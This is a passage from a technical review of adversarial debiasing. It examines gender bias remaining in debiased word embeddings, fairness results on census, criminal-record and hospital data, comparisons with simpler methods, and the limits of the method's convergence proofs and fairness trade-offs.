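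Gonen and Goldberg tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe whose training tries to confine gender to the last number in each vector. They measured each word's original bias by its projection on the he–she direction before debiasing, and excluded words that are gendered by definition. They then ran several tests:

- They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and let a standard algorithm sort the vectors into two clusters without telling it about gender. They checked how well the clusters matched the original bias.
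- They counted the share of male-biased words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated this with the word's original bias. They repeated this for a list of professions.
- They trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested whether it could identify the original bias of 4,000 others.

| | Hard debiasing: before | after | GN-GloVe: standard GloVe | debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
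| Clusters matching gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Both debiased embeddings also still associated women's first names with family and men's with careers, to a statistically significant degree.

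Some of this may not be bias. The most female-biased words in the test included *breastfeeding* and *bra*, and the most male-biased included *rookie* and *training camp*. These words would probably form two clusters by subject alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that *mathematician* and *geometry* both lean male but are similar for good reasons. They had also described "indirect bias", in which gender makes two gender-neutral words more similar. By their measure, gender explained 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*.

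Gonen and Goldberg would reply that the cause matters less than how the vectors are used. In their example, a résumé-screening program whose training data favour men can learn to reject applicants whose résumés contain some female-associated words, then extend this to other such words, without ever using *he* or *she*. This argument is convincing for anyone who feeds the vectors into another model, but it matters less for someone who only wants better analogies. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) still cites their critique as evidence that debiasing leaves bias in word embeddings.

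In a footnote, Gonen and Goldberg say they expect similar results for the 2018 adversarial method, because it relies on the same definition of bias, but they did not check. This is plausible, since the 2018 transform also removes only one direction, but Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment suggests it may be only partly right. When they removed their adversarial direction from GloVe, the visible clustering by gender decreased significantly. However, non-linear classifiers could still predict gender, including one of the same type as Gonen and Goldberg's.

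### Kenna's test

In *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, Kenna (2021) tested the footnote's claim and got a different result. Kenna trained a word embedding on Kafka's novella *Metamorphosis*, which gave vectors for the 1,312 words that occur at least twice. Kenna then applied a form of hard debiasing to one copy of the embedding and trained another copy further against an adversary. Kenna repeated the clustering test with the 200 most biased words in each direction and measured the neighbour correlation.

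| Embedding | Clusters matching gender | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Not debiased | 99.4% | 0.884 |
| Linear removal of the he–she direction | 88.9% | 0.693 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 66% | 0.431 |

Perfect mixing would give 50% in the clustering test, so adversarial debiasing left some of the pattern but removed far more of it than the linear method did. Kenna tried other training settings, and all of them did better than the linear method.

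However, Kenna tested a different version of the 2018 method from the one Zhang and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues kept the word vectors fixed and learned one vector w, whereas Kenna's training changed the word vectors themselves, so each of the 1,312 words could move separately in 300 dimensions. This gives the model far more ways to increase the adversary's error, and it requires the original corpus. Kenna's adversary also had a different task, predicting a word's gender component from that word's own vector. Kenna defined gender by the single pair he–she and recalculated the components every ten rounds as the vectors moved.

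Kenna's small vocabulary makes the tests harder to compare. The 400 "most biased" words are 30% of that vocabulary, while Gonen and Goldberg's 1,000 were about 4% of theirs, so Kenna's list must include many words with little bias.

More seriously, Kenna did not measure whether the debiased vectors still captured word meanings. Random vectors would also mix the two groups and remove the neighbour correlation. The adversarial embedding also had 750 more rounds of training than the others, and Kenna reports no comparison with an embedding that had the extra rounds but no adversary. The result shows that Gonen and Goldberg's prediction can fail when training changes the embeddings, but it does not test their prediction about the 2018 transform.

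### Replications and later adversarial methods

The closest replication is a student project by Choenni, Filtenborg and colleagues, who rewrote the 2018 experiment in PyTorch and ran it on three sets of word vectors. They say the original used vectors trained on Google News, but according to the 2018 paper, the vectors came from Wikipedia.

The published example uses GloVe to complete the analogy "he is to director as she is to ?". After debiasing, the first answer changed from *assistant* to *co-director*, a clear improvement. But the debiased list still included *chairwoman* and the names *Debra* and *Kathryn*, so the method had not stopped the model from returning female words. The project page gives no overall scores, and this example has the same weakness as the doctor example.

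Other researchers built larger adversarial systems that change already trained word vectors without the original corpus. In *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2020) used an autoencoder, a network that encodes each vector and then reconstructs it from the code. They split the code into 295 numbers for general meaning and 5 for gender. An adversary was trained to predict the gender part from the meaning part, and gradient reversal trained the autoencoder to prevent this. For each neutral word, the system produced a version with the opposite gender and took the midpoint between that version and the original.

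Shin and colleagues asked 18 people to judge 84 analogies produced by different embeddings, both for gender bias and for whether the analogy made sense, which the 2018 paper had not done. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Embedding | Free of gender bias | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.447 | 0.875 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.491 | 0.652 |
| Adversarial, linear version | 0.644 | 0.683 |
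| Adversarial, non-linear version | 0.615 | 0.744 |

The adversarial versions beat hard debiasing on both counts, but their analogies made noticeably less sense than the originals. A similar decline could have gone unnoticed in 2018. In three standard language tasks, including part-of-speech labelling, accuracy fell by at most about a third of a percent on the usual measure. Shin and colleagues also repeated two of Gonen and Goldberg's tests, and their non-linear version showed the least clustering by gender and the weakest neighbour correlation of the methods they compared.

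Even when one adversary has been fooled, another may still detect gender. To address this, Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2022), in *Iterative Adversarial Removal of Gender Bias in Pretrained Word Embeddings*, trained a new non-linear classifier to detect gender in each of 30 rounds. After each round, they adjusted an autoencoder to fool all the classifiers trained so far.

Gaci and colleagues tested the new vectors in a system for coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", *she* refers to the physician, but a biased system may choose the secretary. With the original GloVe vectors, the system scored 74.3 on sentences that fit the stereotype and 50.2 on sentences that contradict it, a gap of 24.2 points. The debiased vectors reduced the gap to 20.0 points and hardly changed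 performance on ordinary text. The improvement was modest, and a method without an adversary achieved nearly the same result, with a gap of 20.5. They note that the system's training data may account for some of the remaining gap.

Both teams also used SemBias, a set of 440 questions, each with four pairs of words. One pair differs in gender by definition, such as *gentleman* and *lady*, one reflects a stereotype, such as *doctor* and *nurse*, and two have nothing to do with gender. An embedding passes a question if the difference between the words in the definitional pair is the most nearly parallel to the difference between *he* and *she*. The original GloVe vectors passed 80% of the questions. Shin and colleagues' linear version passed all of them, and Gaci and colleagues' vectors passed 95%.

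These scores deserve some caution because SemBias relies on the same he–she direction that Gonen and Goldberg criticise, so an embedding can score well and still have hidden bias among neutral words. The results also vary between laboratories. After hard debiasing, Shin and colleagues report 88% and Gaci and colleagues report 76%, although both teams report identical scores for the original GloVe vectors. Hard debiasing therefore appears to help in one paper and harm in the other.

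Tests that go beyond the he–she direction are less favourable. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that repeatedly trains a classifier and uses its gradients to decide what to remove. On GloVe, the method reduced the neighbour correlation for professions from 0.852 to 0.598, so much of the pattern remained. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues extended the linear contest to several families of non-linear adversary. They could usually make gender much harder to detect for the adversary used in training, but a small neural network not used in training still recovered it with 97% accuracy every time.

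## How well does it work on ordinary prediction tasks?

Most fairness research uses tables with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them, such as age or occupation. On one of these, the Adult dataset, Zhang and colleagues made the model's error rates for men and women nearly equal, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. Later results are less consistent. In the broadest recent comparison, adversarial debiasing often ranks well, but its ranking changes a lot from one dataset to the next. In a smaller comparison, its results varied so much between runs that a simple penalty was the better choice.

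### The 2018 census experiment

The predictor was a logistic regression that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It used every column except a survey weight, so sex was among its inputs. The fairness goal was equality of odds, so the adversary also received the true label y.

The adversary had only a handful of weights. It first sharpened the score:

$$s = \sigma\big((1+|c|)\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat{y})\big),$$

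where σ is the logistic curve, σ⁻¹ is its inverse and c is a learned number. If c is 0, s equals ŷ. If c is 9, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.02, so s is almost a yes-or-no decision but still has a gradient. The adversary then guessed the person's sex from a weighted sum of s, sy and s(1 − y), plus a constant. The last two terms let it treat high and low earners differently.

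At first, training got stuck in poor solutions, and the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds. Zhang and colleagues improved this by setting α, the strength of the push against the adversary, to √t, where t counts the training steps. They also made the predictor's step size η proportional to 1/t, so that αη shrinks towards zero and the growing α doesn't make training diverge.

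The adversary's formula may also explain the drift. It has no term for y alone, so the adversary can account for most high earners being men only by using s. Using s stops helping only when men and women have the same average s, which is close to demographic parity. Under equality of odds, men still have a higher average because more of them are high earners, so the adversary can still use s to predict sex, and training keeps pushing the predictor past its target. Adding a term for y would fix this. If this explanation is right, the good result below may depend partly on when training stopped.

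### Who gained and who lost

Zhang and colleagues trained the model once with the adversary and once without, and counted the outcomes for 16,281 people in the test set.

| | Without debiasing: predicted low | predicted high | With debiasing: predicted low | predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low earners | 4,711 | 120 | 4,518 | 313 |
| Women, high earners | 265 | 325 | 263 | 327 |
| Men, low earners | 6,907 | 697 | 7,071 | 533 |
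| Men, high earners | 1,194 | 2,062 | 1,416 | 1,840 |

These counts give the following rates:

| | Women: without | with | Men: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| "High earner" predictions that were right | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |

The model came very close to equality of odds, but it recognised only two more high-earning women than before. The gap in false negative rates closed because the model missed 222 more high-earning men.

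Debiasing brought the false positive rates for women and men closer together. The model wrongly classified 193 more low-earning women as high earners and 164 fewer low-earning men. If a lender used these predictions, the women who benefited from debiasing would be almost entirely low earners. A "high earner" prediction also became much less reliable for women, as about half of these predictions were wrong after debiasing. Overall, the model made 249 more errors, 191 of them about women.

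Adversarial debiasing lowered the logistic regression's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, about a sixth of its advantage over a trivial model that predicts "low earner" for everyone. The trivial model is right 76.4% of the time on this test set, and the logistic regression beat it by 9.6 points without debiasing. The trivial model also satisfies all three definitions of fairness perfectly, because it makes the same prediction for everyone.

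The remaining differences between the sexes are not statistically significant (p = 0.25 for low earners and 0.62 for high earners). However, these tests account only for chance in which people ended up in the test set. They can't show whether a second training run would produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy" and report that the wrong settings quickly make it diverge.

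### The comparison with earlier work

The 2018 paper also claims to equalise error rates better than Beutel and colleagues did a year earlier. It lists separate error rates for men and women as theirs, including false positive rates of 3.1% for women and 17.8% for men after debiasing. But Beutel and colleagues reported accuracy and the gaps between the sexes, averaged over ten runs, and gave no separate error rates.

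The gaps for the model without an adversary also differ between the two papers. The rates in the 2018 paper imply gaps of about 7 percentage points among low earners and 12 among high earners, while Beutel and colleagues reported about 11 and 6. They also tested on 8,140 people rather than 16,281 and chose their cut-off differently. Because of these differences, the comparison is not good evidence that the 2018 method is better.

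In most of the earlier paper's tests, an adversary trained on data from only 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, still reduced the gaps considerably. An organisation may therefore need to know the protected attribute for only a small share of its records.

### Criminal records and hospital patients

Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, applied a simplified version of the method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. The protected attribute was race (Black or white). They trained their network on 8,230 records, tested it on 2,213, and compared it with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that affects sentencing and supervision in several US states.

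Their target was demographic parity, and they used plain subtraction with α = 1.

| | COMPAS | Network without adversary | Network with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in share classified as high risk | 18 points | 21 points | 2 points |
| Gap in false negative rates | 22 points | 27 points | 2 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 17 points | 15 points | 1 point |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

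This is a large improvement, and little was lost to achieve it. Demographic parity and equality of odds could both nearly hold because this predictor separated the two labels poorly and was right only 70% of the time. With a more accurate predictor, it would have been harder to satisfy both.

Wadsworth and colleagues also found that their model was slightly less well calibrated than COMPAS. In a calibrated model, people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their race. When they attached the adversary to a hidden layer instead of the output, training became less stable and needed more tuning. Their final accuracy of 70% was higher than the 65% to 66% they list for earlier fairness methods, but the adversary was not the source of that advantage, because their network was equally accurate without it.

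The results in hospitals were weaker. In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs, and tested it on 72,223 patients admitted to four English hospital groups. The protected attribute was ethnicity, with several categories, and they aimed for equality of odds. They measured unfairness by the standard deviation of the true and false positive rates across ethnic groups, which would be zero if equality of odds held.

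Two of the eight results improved clearly. In Oxford, the spread of true positive rates fell from 3.9 to 2.2 points, and in Birmingham the spread of false positive rates fell from 5.1 to 3.9. Five of the others fell by 0.7 points or less, and one did not change. The AUC stayed within 0.01 of its original value everywhere. In a second experiment, with the hospital group as the protected attribute, the two spreads fell from 2.0 to 1.7 points and from 5.3 to 4.8.

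Yang and colleagues' results are better evidence that adversarial training did no harm to accuracy than that it improved fairness, though they conclude that it demonstrably improved fairness. Some ethnic groups were so small that a change of a tenth of a point could easily be chance. The Bedfordshire hospitals, for example, had only 36 Black patients, and only some of them had COVID-19. Yang and colleagues suggest that the uneven group sizes in the training data may have limited the adversary, which fits Beutel and colleagues' finding that balanced data strengthen it.

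Some newer applications provide even less evidence. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (Yesmin and Akter, 2025) uses an adversary to keep predictions of flood damage in Bangladesh from depending on the district. It reports a 41.6% reduction in the largest gap between districts' average predictions, but its test set contained only 17 areas from 11 districts. Its figures are also inconsistent. In a table, the difference in average error between two regions falls from $1.18 million to $0.67 million, but the text gives both regions the same error after debiasing, which would make the difference zero.

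### How it compares with simpler methods

Even if adversarial debiasing improves on no debiasing, it can be a poor choice if a simpler method works better. For demographic parity with two groups, the simplest alternative is to penalize the difference between the groups' average scores.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compared this penalty with adversarial training on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. They repeated each experiment ten times with different data splits. The numbers after ± are standard deviations, and all values are percentages or percentage points.

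| Training method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Penalty on difference in average scores | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz penalty | 83.0 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |
| Maximal-correlation penalty | 80.1 ± 1.4 | 3.8 ± 0.8 | 6.8 ± 3.8 |
| Adversary | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |

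On average, the adversary lowered accuracy by four points and left the demographic parity gap unchanged. The large standard deviation means that some runs narrowed the gap and others widened it. The simple penalty nearly eliminated the parity gap in every run but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, which compares full score distributions rather than their averages, reduced both gaps.

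Liu and colleagues attribute the adversary's unstable results to the difficulty of training two competing networks. Results from the maximal-correlation penalty offer some support for this. That method also relies on an extra network, which estimates how strongly the predictions depend on sex, and the method's accuracy varied about as much as the adversary's.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Liu and colleagues invented the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, so they had an interest in its success. They also tried adversary strengths only between 0.5 and 3.5, while the 2018 schedule passes 3.5 at step 13, so a stronger adversary might have done better. Still, they did not invent the simple penalty, and it reached demographic parity far more reliably than the adversary did.

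Adversarial debiasing did better in a much broader comparison. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) collected 44 datasets and combined them with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each case with five random seeds, which produced 5,440 models. Adversarial debiasing was one of three methods that tended to rank well. The others were grid search, which trains many models under different fairness constraints and picks the best compromise, and a method that transforms the data.

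No method consistently performed best, and adversarial debiasing often had sharp trade-offs between fairness and predictive performance. In many cases, the fairness methods changed the scores by no more than 0.01, so they had practically no effect.

Simson and colleagues also tried to use a dataset's properties to predict how well each method would do. How easily the other columns reveal the protected attribute mattered less for adversarial debiasing than for other methods, though one would expect an adversary's success to depend heavily on it. The proportion of yes-or-no and whole-number columns mattered more, which is a little worrying because that proportion can depend on how a researcher prepares the data rather than on any unfairness in them.

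The seven methods did not include reweighting, which gives each training example a weight so that the protected attribute and the label become independent in the weighted data. With the proportions in the Adult test set, a high-earning woman would count 2.2 times and a high-earning man 0.8 times. Training then proceeds as usual.

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared eight methods on four datasets with 20 random seeds and found reweighting to be among the three most reliable. The other two adjust decisions after training, for example by changing those near the cut-off. Methods that impose constraints during training preserved accuracy better but reduced the gaps less. The models were trained on artificial data, generated with added noise to protect people's privacy, so these results may not hold for ordinary data.

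Angelozzi and Arcolezi did not test an adversary, so their results don't show whether reweighting is better than adversarial debiasing. The results do suggest that reweighting has a practical advantage. It works with collections of decision trees, which are popular for tabular data and made up two of their three model types, whereas the 2018 method needs a predictor trained with gradients.

Reweighting or a simple penalty is therefore a sensible first choice for a new table of data. An adversary is worth the extra work if it beats them over several runs. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Debiasing*, a guide for practitioners, also lists unstable training and the need for careful tuning among the method's limitations.

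### Is the Adult dataset a good test?

Many of these results come from a single 1994 census dataset. Only 24% of the people in the 2018 test set are high earners, which is why a model that ignores its inputs does so well. The test set has only 590 high-earning women, so the false negative rate for women is uncertain by about four points in either direction. Small differences between methods on this measure mean little unless researchers repeat the experiment on many splits.

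Research groups also prepare the data differently. Before any debiasing, accuracy was 82.3% for Beutel and colleagues, 85.6% for Liu and colleagues and 86.0% for Zhang and colleagues. These differences are as large as the drop in accuracy from some fairness methods, so comparing results across papers can be misleading.

Simson and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, citing known problems such as contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and serious coding mistakes. Even a clean dataset would be a poor guide to results on others. Parikh and colleagues used a technique without an adversary to make a model's representations of people with the same label similar across groups. The technique reduced the equality of odds gap from 0.28 to 0.08 on Adult, but increased it from 0.20 to 0.28 on a dataset about crime in American communities.

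ACSIncome, a newer census dataset, draws on the American Community Survey and lets researchers choose the state and the income threshold. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used its Utah data and set the threshold at the median income, about $38,000. Half the people therefore count as high earners, and a model that gives everyone the same prediction is right only half the time.

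## What do the proofs guarantee, and what does success cost?

Zhang and colleagues prove that a predictor is fair if even the best possible adversary fails against it. They don't prove that training produces such a predictor, and when accuracy and fairness conflict, their update rule has no exact fixed point. Even if training succeeds, every predictor that satisfies demographic parity must make a minimum number of errors when base rates differ between groups.

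### What follows if the best adversary fails

The entropy of the protected attribute, H(Z), is the lowest average cross-entropy loss anyone can achieve by guessing Z from group proportions alone. In the 2018 census test set, where a third of the people are women, it is 0.64. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the lowest loss for someone who also knows the true label Y. It is slightly lower here, at 0.61, because most high earners are men.

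Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 2 concerns demographic parity and has four premises:

- Z has separate values, such as male and female.
- The adversary receives only the prediction Ŷ.
- The adversary is optimal, so no other way of guessing Z from Ŷ has a lower average loss.
- The adversary's loss is nevertheless H(Z).

It follows that Ŷ is independent of Z. An optimal adversary's loss is H(Z|Ŷ), which would be lower than H(Z) if Ŷ and Z were dependent, and that would contradict the last premise. In Proposition 3, the adversary also receives the true label Y, and H(Z|Y) replaces H(Z), so the conclusion becomes equality of odds. Both arguments also work for continuous variables.

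The proofs are correct, but the last two premises together nearly amount to the conclusion. In practice, the proofs provide a target for the adversary's loss, such as 0.64 or 0.61. Reaching that target proves little if the adversary is weak. If the adversary is restricted to linear regression, for example, it means only that Ŷ has no linear relationship with Z. Suppose every woman gets a score of 0.5, half the men get 0.2 and the other half get 0.8. The average is 0.5 in both groups, so a linear adversary learns nothing about sex from the score, even though the score fully determines it.

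Adding more tests of this kind doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that for any finite list of criteria comparing group averages, two groups can meet every criterion and still have different distributions.

### Does training make the adversary fail?

Proposition 1 is meant to show that it does. Its premises are:

- The adversary's loss L_A is smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) in the adversary's weights U and concave (dome-shaped) in the predictor's weights W.
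- Some weights W₀ make the predictor give everyone the same output.
- Some weights U₀ make the adversary's loss independent of the predictor, and equal to the lowest loss possible when everyone gets the same output.
- Training converges, to W* and U*.

The conclusion is that L_A(W*, U*) = L_A(W*, U₀), so the adversary gains nothing from the prediction. The proof is a chain:

$$L_A(W^*,U_0) \ge L_A(W^*,U^*) \ge L_A(W_0,U^*) \ge L_A(W_0,U_0) = L_A(W^*,U_0).$$

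The first step holds because the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights, so the weights it converges to minimize that loss. The second holds because the same loss is concave in the predictor's weights, so the weights the predictor converges to maximize it. The last two steps follow from the definition of U₀. Since the chain begins and ends with the same number, all its terms are equal.

Zhang and colleagues admit in a footnote that "these assumptions are not satisfied in most use cases involving neural networks". They can also fail for much simpler models. If the predictor outputs a weighted sum of its inputs and a logistic regression guesses Z from that sum, the adversary's loss is convex in W, not concave as the proofs assume. A point where the gradient vanishes may then be a minimum of that loss, where the predictor's output is as useful to that adversary as possible.

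The paper's two main experiments also violate the premises. In the word-embedding experiment, the predictor can remove at most one direction from the analogy vector, so no weights give the same output for every question. In the census experiment, the adversary's formula has no separate term for the true label, so an adversary that ignores the score must also ignore the label, which gives a loss of 0.64. If everyone had the same score, the adversary could use the label to lower its loss to 0.61, so the required U₀ doesn't exist.

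The assumptions of Propositions 1 and 2 are also hard to satisfy together. Proposition 2 assumes an adversary that can detect any pattern, which in practice usually means a neural network with hidden layers. Proposition 1 assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in its weights, which is generally not true of such a network.

Training can fail to converge even when the loss is convex in one network's weights and concave in the other's. Suppose each network has one weight, w for the predictor and u for the adversary, there is no main task, and the adversary's loss is wu. This loss is linear in each weight, so it is both convex and concave in each, and both gradients are zero at (0, 0). If the two networks update at the same time, the steps are w ← w + ηu and u ← u − ηw. Each update multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by 1 + η², so the weights spiral outwards.

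In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) found a related problem in the method that gradient reversal comes from, where gradient descent can violate the optimizer's convergence guarantees. They replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which combine several gradient calculations in each step, and improved results by up to 3.5% with less than half the training iterations.

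### Where can the predictor come to rest?

As before, let g and h be the gradients of the predictor's and the adversary's losses with respect to W. Under the 2018 rule, the predictor stops moving only if

$$(g - \operatorname{proj}_h g) - \alpha h = 0.$$

The part in brackets is perpendicular to h, while αh lies along h. Two perpendicular vectors can cancel only if both are zero, so h must be zero. Zhang and colleagues define the projection as zero in that case, which leaves g = 0. Both gradients must therefore be zero at the same point.

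This is a problem when a fair model has to be less accurate. For a logistic regression, g is zero only at the weights of the model trained without debiasing. The fair model in the earlier artificial example has different weights. At those weights, the best adversary doesn't use the score, so h is zero. But g is not zero, so the next step moves the predictor away from fairness.

A predictor with a single weight w illustrates this. Let its loss be (w − 1)²/2, so it is most accurate at w = 1. Suppose the adversary is optimal at every step and has a loss of c − w²/2, where c is its loss when it ignores the prediction. The predictor is fair only at w = 0. The gradients of the two losses are g = w − 1 and h = −w.

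With only one weight, g always lies along h, so the projection removes all of g whenever h is nonzero. The update is then w ← (1 − ηα)w, which brings w closer to the fair point, w = 0. But if w ever equals 0 exactly, the projection disappears and the next step moves w to η.

Real predictors have many weights, and training estimates h from small random batches. Near a fair point the true h is close to zero, so the estimate is mostly noise. The projection then removes a nearly random direction and leaves most of g. The predictor keeps drifting away from the fair point and being pushed back, and it settles only if the step size shrinks.

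In the 2018 census experiment, the step size η shrank as 1/t, where t counts the steps, but the push against the adversary, αη, shrank only as 1/√t. Over 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent, the factors 1/t add up to about 10 and the factors 1/√t to about 199, so the schedule increasingly favours fairness. But the weights can stop changing because the steps have become tiny, without having reached a good solution.

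Plain gradient reversal behaves differently. It rests where g = λh, which in the one-weight example gives

$$w - 1 = -\lambda w, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 4, the predictor stops at w = 0.2, where the adversary's advantage, w²/2, is 0.02, compared with 0.5 at the most accurate model. A larger λ reduces the advantage further, but no finite λ removes it. Gradient reversal therefore has a resting point, but some unfairness remains there. The 2018 rule, which is meant to achieve complete fairness, has no resting point.

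Celis and Keswani point out that the 2018 paper has no convergence guarantee, and they prove one for their own version of the rule. Their proof assumes that neither gradient is more than a fixed number of times longer than the other. The two gradients can then reach zero only together, so the proof excludes any fair point where accuracy could still improve, which is the conflict that makes convergence difficult. The theorem also requires α to shrink more slowly than 1/√t, but their main experiments used 0.1/√t, which narrowly fails this condition.

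### The minimum cost of demographic parity

Even if training reaches demographic parity, it can't avoid a certain number of errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates:

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge |p_0 - p_1|.$$

Under demographic parity, the predictor gives a positive prediction to the same share r of each group. If a share p of a group is truly positive, the predictor must be wrong for at least a fraction |p − r| of that group, because the predicted and true shares differ by that much. For two groups with true shares p₀ and p₁, the error rates therefore add up to at least |p₀ − r| + |p₁ − r|, which is at least |p₀ − p₁| by the triangle inequality.

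In the census test set, 590 of 5,421 women (10.9%) and 3,256 of 10,860 men (30.0%) are high earners. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 19.1 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.5% or more. How the errors are divided depends on r. If the predictor labels 30% of each group as high earners, it could in principle classify every man correctly, but it would misclassify at least 1,035 women. Overall accuracy could still reach 93.6%, because women are the smaller group.

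The bound applies to every method, but models' error rates are often already far above it. Without debiasing, the 2018 logistic regression had error rates of 7.1% for women and 17.4% for men, a total of 24.5 points. The bound therefore doesn't show that demographic parity must make this model less accurate. The bound matters more for very accurate models.

Zhao and Gordon also trained a neural network on the Adult dataset, with an adversary attached to its last hidden layer. They increased the weight of the adversary's term in steps. All results are in percent or percentage points.

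| Weight of adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Difference in group errors | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

Most of the parity gap disappeared with little increase in error. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 points but raised the overall error by 3.5 points. At a weight of 50, the network had lost about half its advantage over predicting "low earner" for everyone.

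Zhao and Gordon rightly consider these results consistent with their theory, but the theory doesn't explain the errors above its minimum. If parity holds only approximately, that minimum is the difference in base rates minus the parity gap. At a weight of 5, it is 19.7 − 3.2 = 16.5 points, well below the actual 29.5. The remaining 13 points must come from something else, such as the limits of the data or the training.

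### Why equality of odds escapes the bound

The bound depends on equal rates of positive predictions, which equality of odds doesn't require, so a perfect predictor remains possible.

For an imperfect predictor, equality of odds can still reduce accuracy. Matsui Smola and Smola examined this on three datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, by choosing the best decision thresholds for each group. Exact equality of odds reduced accuracy only in the group whose outcomes were easier to predict, because the predictor could separate positives from negatives no better there than in the other group.

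Removing the last small violation can reduce a predictor's usefulness the most. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, measures usefulness by how much information the predictor gives about the true label. Choosing at random between two predictors gives any compromise between them, and Xu uses this to prove that each further reduction in the violation lowers usefulness by at least as much as the one before. On the Bank dataset (about 45,000 records), usefulness remained high until the violation was close to zero, then fell steeply. Tolerating a small violation may therefore be sensible.

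Xu also identifies a case where requiring exact equality of odds loses only the usefulness that Z would have added as an input. If the other inputs contain no information about Z beyond what the label contains, the best predictor under exact equality of odds is as useful as the best one that never receives Z. Xu acknowledges that raw data may not meet this condition, and data with many proxies generally won't.

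Equality of odds is also the better target when the link between Z and the label exists only in the training data. *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs trained on pictures with too few dark-furred dogs. A classifier that ignores fur colour and identifies every animal correctly still gives answers correlated with fur colour on these pictures, because fur colour is correlated with species in them. An adversary that enforces plain independence would penalise this classifier, but one that also receives the label would not. Reimers and colleagues prove this for linear relationships. They note that their model doesn't fit cases such as predicting absence from work, where sex also affects the outcome when the system is in use.

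### What a representation without Z can achieve

A representation that is independent of the protected attribute Z ensures demographic parity but not equal error rates, because the same representation can correspond to different outcome rates in different groups.

A hypothetical lender uses a representation with only two values, 0 and 1. In each group, half the applicants have the value 0 and half have the value 1. The lender approves everyone with the value 1.

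| | Repayers among those with 1 | Repayers among those with 0 | Error rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 20% | 10% | 83% | 0% |
| Group B | 40% | 0% | 30% | 100% | 37.5% |

The representation reveals nothing about the applicant's group, and the approval rate is 50% in both groups, but the error rate is 10% in group A and 30% in group B. These error rates add up to 40 points, which equals the difference between the base rates of 60% and 20%, so this lender makes as few errors as Zhao and Gordon's bound allows. Zhao and Gordon also prove that error rates must be similar if the representation is independent of Z, the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups. The last condition does not hold in the table. In their experiment, the difference in error rates stayed near 11 points even as the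 parity gap almost closed.

One might therefore want a representation that is independent of Z both overall and among people with the same label. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, such a representation contains no information about the label. They also calculate how much unfairness a useful predictor needs. For yes-or-no decisions,

$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \le \frac{\text{demographic parity gap} + \text{equality of odds gap}}{\text{difference in base rates}},$$

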